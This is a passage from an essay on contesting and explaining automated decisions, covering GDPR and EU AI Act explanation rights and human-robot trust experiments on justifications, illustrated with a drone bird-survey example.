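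A successful challenge cannot undo a flight, but it can lead to several remedies. If recording the footage broke a promise, the operator should delete it and perhaps compensate the people in it. If a premise was wrong, the operator should correct it and find the other flights that relied on it. An outdated map of houses, for example, could have affected every flight since January. If the weights themselves were unreasonable, the body that approved them has to reconsider them. In each case the reviewer should set a deadline and record whether the operator met it.

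Challenges also need limits, because an objector who could ground the drone just by complaining would have a veto. One compromise is to let the survey continue, with the drone following the more protective plan over the disputed area until the operator answers the challenge. This gives her a reason to answer quickly, because she loses data in the meantime.

### What EU law grants

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. It applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing of personal data and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the decision was allowed because of a contract or her consent, she can also give her own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

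The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract that would have cost about ten euros a month, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

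The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful account. The suggestion about different data is more troubling, because a company could present only the change that makes its system look fair, just as the bank mentions income and hides discrimination.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also lets a person ask a deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that the deployer takes on the basis of output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a human takes the final decision.

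Annex III includes systems that triage patients in emergency health care, so a patient in a hospital like the one Boltz and colleagues describe could probably invoke Article 86. A resident near the reserve probably could not, because the choice between plans A and B is not a decision about her and Annex III does not list bird surveys. She would have data protection rights over footage that identifies her, but the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions would probably not apply to the flight plan.

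Even where Article 86 applies, it grants an explanation, not a justification. The deployer has to describe the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not expressly require the deployer to compare it with the rejected options or defend the priorities. The article also gives no power to overturn the decision. A reserve that wants people to be able to contest its trade-offs would have to provide for that itself, for instance in its licence.

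### How people respond to a robot's reasons

Psychologists have tested whether justifications make people more willing to accept a robot's actions. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, a 2025 preprint, reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on robots that face conflicting norms and have to violate one of them. The preprint defines an explanation as a statement of why the robot acted, and a justification as one that also identifies the norms and values the action upheld.

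Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even among people who disagreed with what the robot had done. The preprint concludes that people can blame a robot for a particular act and still consider it generally competent to make trustworthy decisions.

Other work suggests the same. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Malle and Phillips of robots in moral dilemmas in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*. In that study, justifications based on moral principles preserved trust and reduced blame, but correct causal explanations did not. In his talk *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, Malle reported that justifications support trust despite moral disagreement, for humans as well as robots, and that about a fifth of people decline to judge robots on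 moral trustworthiness at all.

Hanson and colleagues studied what a robot should say when it refuses an order. In their opening example, Alice asks a robot to fetch Bob's backpack so that she can guess the password to his laptop. The request is wrong, and the robot is also too weak to carry the backpack. If it mentions only its weakness, Alice may conclude that a stronger robot would help her. The experiment varied how wrong and how difficult an order was, and the results suggest that a robot should consistently include the moral reason. The same would hold if someone asked an operator for close-ups of a neighbour's garden. Saying only that the camera can't zoom that far would leave the wrong impression, even if it were true.

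An experiment by Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, complicates this picture. In it, 44 students played scouts in a simulated military mission, following a partner who was supposed to steer them around explosives. Half had a human partner and half a robot. During each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead of them. On one mission, the partner then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route, knowing the danger, because they were losing time. The students rated their partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and integrity:

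| Explanation and quality rated | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Sensor error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Sensor error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Deliberate choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Deliberate choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Deliberate choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

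The explosion lowered the partner's benevolence rating, and the rating fell further when the partner admitted a deliberate trade-off. When the partner blamed the sensor instead, the rating returned to its original level. Kox and colleagues found no difference between human and robot partners.

The two results are compatible. The partner in the simulation mentioned a goal, speed, but did not appeal to a moral norm, so its statement was closer to what the preprint calls an explanation. The students were also in the path of the danger, whereas the preprint describes its participants as observers. Residents under a flight path are more like the students, although one simulated scenario with 44 students is weak evidence about them. *The Power of Justifications* does not establish that a justification will work on the people who bear the loss.

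Studies of how robots can repair trust have produced mixed results, according to *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, which compares explanation with apology, denial, compensation and silence.

These experiments suggest that justifications help people. Residents who disagree with plan B can still learn what the reserve values, see that it considered their privacy, and judge how it is likely to treat them next time. The scouts learned that their partner had put speed ahead of their safety, and it was sensible of them to think it less benevolent, so a justification can help people by lowering their trust.

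The experiments cannot show that an accepted justification is sound. In the simulation, a researcher in the next room controlled the partner, and both explanations came from a script. No sensor had failed, yet the explanation that one had failed completely or almost completely repaired trust in two of the three qualities. People may also respond to how plausible a reason sounds, even if it is false. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch examine the hidden risks and bad intentions that people imagine behind an overly generous offer. In earlier studies, a robot had justified such an offer by saying that it had eaten cookies with friends, which they consider implausible for a robot.

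The result about the scouts gives an operator a reason to present a trade-off as a malfunction. If the drone flies plan A and disturbs six nests, she may lose less trust by blaming a faulty sensor than by admitting that the reserve had put coverage first. Residents could not tell from her letter which explanation was true, but a reviewer could check the decision record, which would show that, before the drone took off, the planner had predicted six disturbances.
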